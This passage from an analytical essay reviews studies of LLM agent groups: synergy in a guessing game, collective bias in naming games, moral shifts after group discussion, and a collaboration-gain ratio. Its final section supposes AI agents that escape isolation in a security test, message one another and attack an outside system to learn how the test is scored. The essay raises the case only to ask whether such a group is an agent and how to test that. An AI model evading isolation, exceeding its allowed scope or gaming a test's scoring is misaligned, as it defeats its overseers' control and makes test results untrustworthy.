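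But the pooled test reacts to anything that makes p-values too low, including a flaw in the comparison. Shuffling the rounds destroys coordination, but also other patterns, such as each agent's tendency to settle down as its range narrows. With 600 groups, even a small bias of this kind could look like overwhelming evidence. Riedl checked for it by removing each agent's trend over time and, separately, by comparing the groups with simulated agents that only halve the range. The typical score stayed above zero in both cases. After the correction for trends, the median was about 0.07 bits, compared with roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the group's error, and more than a quarter of the groups scored below zero. The effect is probably real but small, and it would be a mistake to single out any one of these groups as a collective.

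The results from other models are also a reason for caution. For Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of groups were individually significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pooled p-value was 0.66, though the corrected scores were clearly above zero when the agents had personas. The second measure is also sensitive to method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the third kind did not. When he used the simulated agents for comparison, only the third kind did. He prefers the second comparison because it is stricter, but synergy is not yet well established if the kind of group that shows it changes with the baseline.

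### Stable groups with little synergy

Riedl describes the groups whose agents considered the others as stable, integrated and goal-directed. Agents in these groups kept to distinct roles more often than agents in the other groups, and the groups' errors were more predictable. But these groups also had the fewest pairs that showed synergy, where two agents together give information that neither gives alone. Adding a third agent to the best pair gave almost no further information about the group's next error. The groups' stability seems to have come from agents responding in similar ways to the same feedback, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

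Riedl argues that a good group needs both synergy and overlap between its members. In his data, neither alone predicted success, but groups with more of both in their early rounds did better. Members who considered one another may have helped their group win by increasing its synergy, but the evidence for this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

It is hard to find an aim in this experiment that belongs to the group. Riedl gave every agent the goal of helping its group reach the number, and in the third condition also told it to complement the others. The expectations, too, belonged to individual agents. One chose 6 because it reasoned that others might choose 4, 5, 7 or 8. The only state they all shared was the message that the last total had been too high or too low, which guided them much as the current temperature guides a thermostat.

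The agents' reasoning also shows what happens when a member has no adequate model of the group. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3 sometimes noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and kept rereading the rules without realising that the others had changed their guesses. Some suspected this but couldn't work out what to do. Riedl had to instruct the agents to repeat their last guess after reconsidering it more than once. An observer will learn more about why these groups failed from such reasoning than from any measure of the group as a whole.

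### Biases that appear only in company

Testing the members of a group one at a time can still give a misleading idea of what they will do together. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents in a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name, such as a letter, from a list. They gained points if their picks matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and didn't know that it belonged to a population, yet the populations settled on a common name. Some names won much more often than others, even when agents had no preference between them on their first choice.

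An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent with no history is equally likely to say A or B, but after a failed match, an agent that said A switches 60% of the time and one that said B switches 40% of the time. In the first round, half the pairs fail to match. Each failed pair contains one agent that said A and one that said B, so on average 60% of their next choices are B. If the pairs that matched stick to their choice, B's share rises from 50% to 55%, and after another round of random meetings it is about 60%.

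This bias follows from how the members respond to failure, though asking each agent for its first choice would not reveal it. That test, like giving a lone ant a choice between eight nests, leaves out the situation in which the member normally acts. This is good evidence that safety tests should include groups, but much weaker evidence that the population prefers B as an agent would.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game. Their training text includes descriptions of such experiments and of how they usually end. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues say that more work is needed and that they have preliminary results on how populations of models differ from single ones. The objection is stronger against the finding that a convention forms than against the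 finding of collective bias, because an agent could know that people eventually agree on a name without knowing which one.

AI models' moral judgements can also change when they discuss a dilemma in a group. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. In one condition, an agent considered the dilemma alone and rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and then reflected privately.

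Agents that had been in a discussion found it more acceptable to harm someone directly. In dilemmas involving direct harm, the odds of an agent's rating falling above any given point on the scale rose by about 80%. Ratings of harm caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch, did not change significantly. All six models showed the effect. It was largest for Google's Gemma 3, where the odds rose roughly fivefold, and smallest for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three.

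Groups of people shift in the same direction, and one study attributes this to closer attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues looked for an equivalent explanation in each model by varying whether an act broke a rule and whether it did more good than harm. They conclude that the "mechanism" differs between models, by which they mean patterns in the answers, as they didn't examine the models' internal workings. GPT-4.1 became readier to break a rule when the benefit was high, while Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to acts with the worst outcomes. Some of these patterns are unclear. They report that groups became more impartial between strangers and friends overall, but their separate figures show this impartiality falling in five of the six models. Willingness to cause harm as a means to an end rose in five, so it seems a more likely explanation for the shift.

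The agents gave their final ratings individually and in private, so the discussion had changed what each of them said, and the group did not hold a judgement that its members rejected. The comparison also does not separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of reading a longer argument, because the solo agents had no six-round discussion to read. A useful control would be a single agent that wrote both sides of the debate itself. If its ratings rose just as much, the change would have come from the text of the debate rather than from the group.

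### When every member is the same model

The control is possible because the members are copies, which also makes it difficult to say what counts as a member. Two copies of GPT-4.1 have the same internal settings and differ only in the text they are working from. A discussion among three copies therefore has one participant responding to its own output if the member is the model, or three nearly identical participants if each running copy is a member. In Riedl's experiment, a paragraph about a character was enough to give some copies lasting roles, and the choice of characters in a group made no detectable difference.

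In a group made up of copies of the same AI system, the claim that a pattern survives a change of members is almost trivial. If one copy replaces another and receives its text, nothing that could affect the outcome has changed. When an office worker leaves, her successor has to learn the job, so a routine that continues has survived a real change. The closest parallel among copies would be losing the text.

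A group made up of copies of one AI model can still pass the test that a group's forecast should not just repeat one member's. Suppose three copies replace the three analysts, and each reads a different file of evidence. Each could arrive at 75% while combining their forecasts in the shared record gives 96%, as before. But the copies also share their mistakes. If the model always gives too much weight to both building permits and customer calls, its three forecasts are no longer independent, and multiplying the odds will make the group overconfident, like the analysts who had all read the same newsletter.

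Copies also make it easy to mistake extra effort for cooperation. According to Genewein and colleagues, groups of AI agents today often gain efficiency by working in parallel and not by specialising, since their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to correct for this with a ratio:

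collaboration gain = performance of the group ÷ best performance of a single agent with the same resources

If a group solves 60 problems out of 100, and one agent with the same computing budget solves 50, the gain is 1.2. If the single agent also solves 60, the gain is 1 and the group has merely used more computing power. The gain in Riedl's game would probably be well below 1. Ten guesses between 0 and 50 add up to between 0 and 500, and one agent that controlled all ten could find any target in that range in at most nine rounds. Riedl didn't set out to show that groups do better than single agents, however.

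The ratio is a sensible standard for engineers, although nobody can be sure they have found the best a single agent could do. It doesn't identify group agents. A ratio above 1 shows that the organisation helps, as it does on a production line, and a group agent could easily score below 1, as many committees presumably do.

### A thousand agents and one attack

Suppose a company tests 1,000 AI agents on a computer security task. The company intends to keep them isolated from one another, but they find a way to exchange messages, and about 600 of them attack a system outside the test. Their messages suggest that most of them want to find out how the test is scored.

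These agents exchange messages and many of them work on the same attack, so their similar behavior isn't just coincidence. But it could still be joint action of the kind List finds in a strike. Agents built on similar models and facing similar tasks might each want to know how the scoring works, and the common aim would then be just the aim of each participant. The number of agents that join doesn't help decide whether the group is itself an agent, since about 600 out of 1,000 would join if each independently had a 60% chance of joining.

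By Pettit's standard, the strangers who form a human chain on the beach are not a group agent. The 600 would be one only if there were a fact about what they would have done together if the first plan had failed or half of them had stopped running. We could credit them with a model of the future only if we found a plan or prediction in their shared messages that guided what they did and was not just one agent's plan for the others to follow.

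Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation by changing the messages between agents and keeping everything else the same. If the agents made the same attempts without any messages, they would be many similar agents acting alike. If the attempts ended only when one particular agent stopped sending messages, the group would be more like the company that follows its head of planning. The best evidence for a group agent would be a record that many agents had contributed to, and that newly started agents who had not written it adopted and revised when a plan failed.
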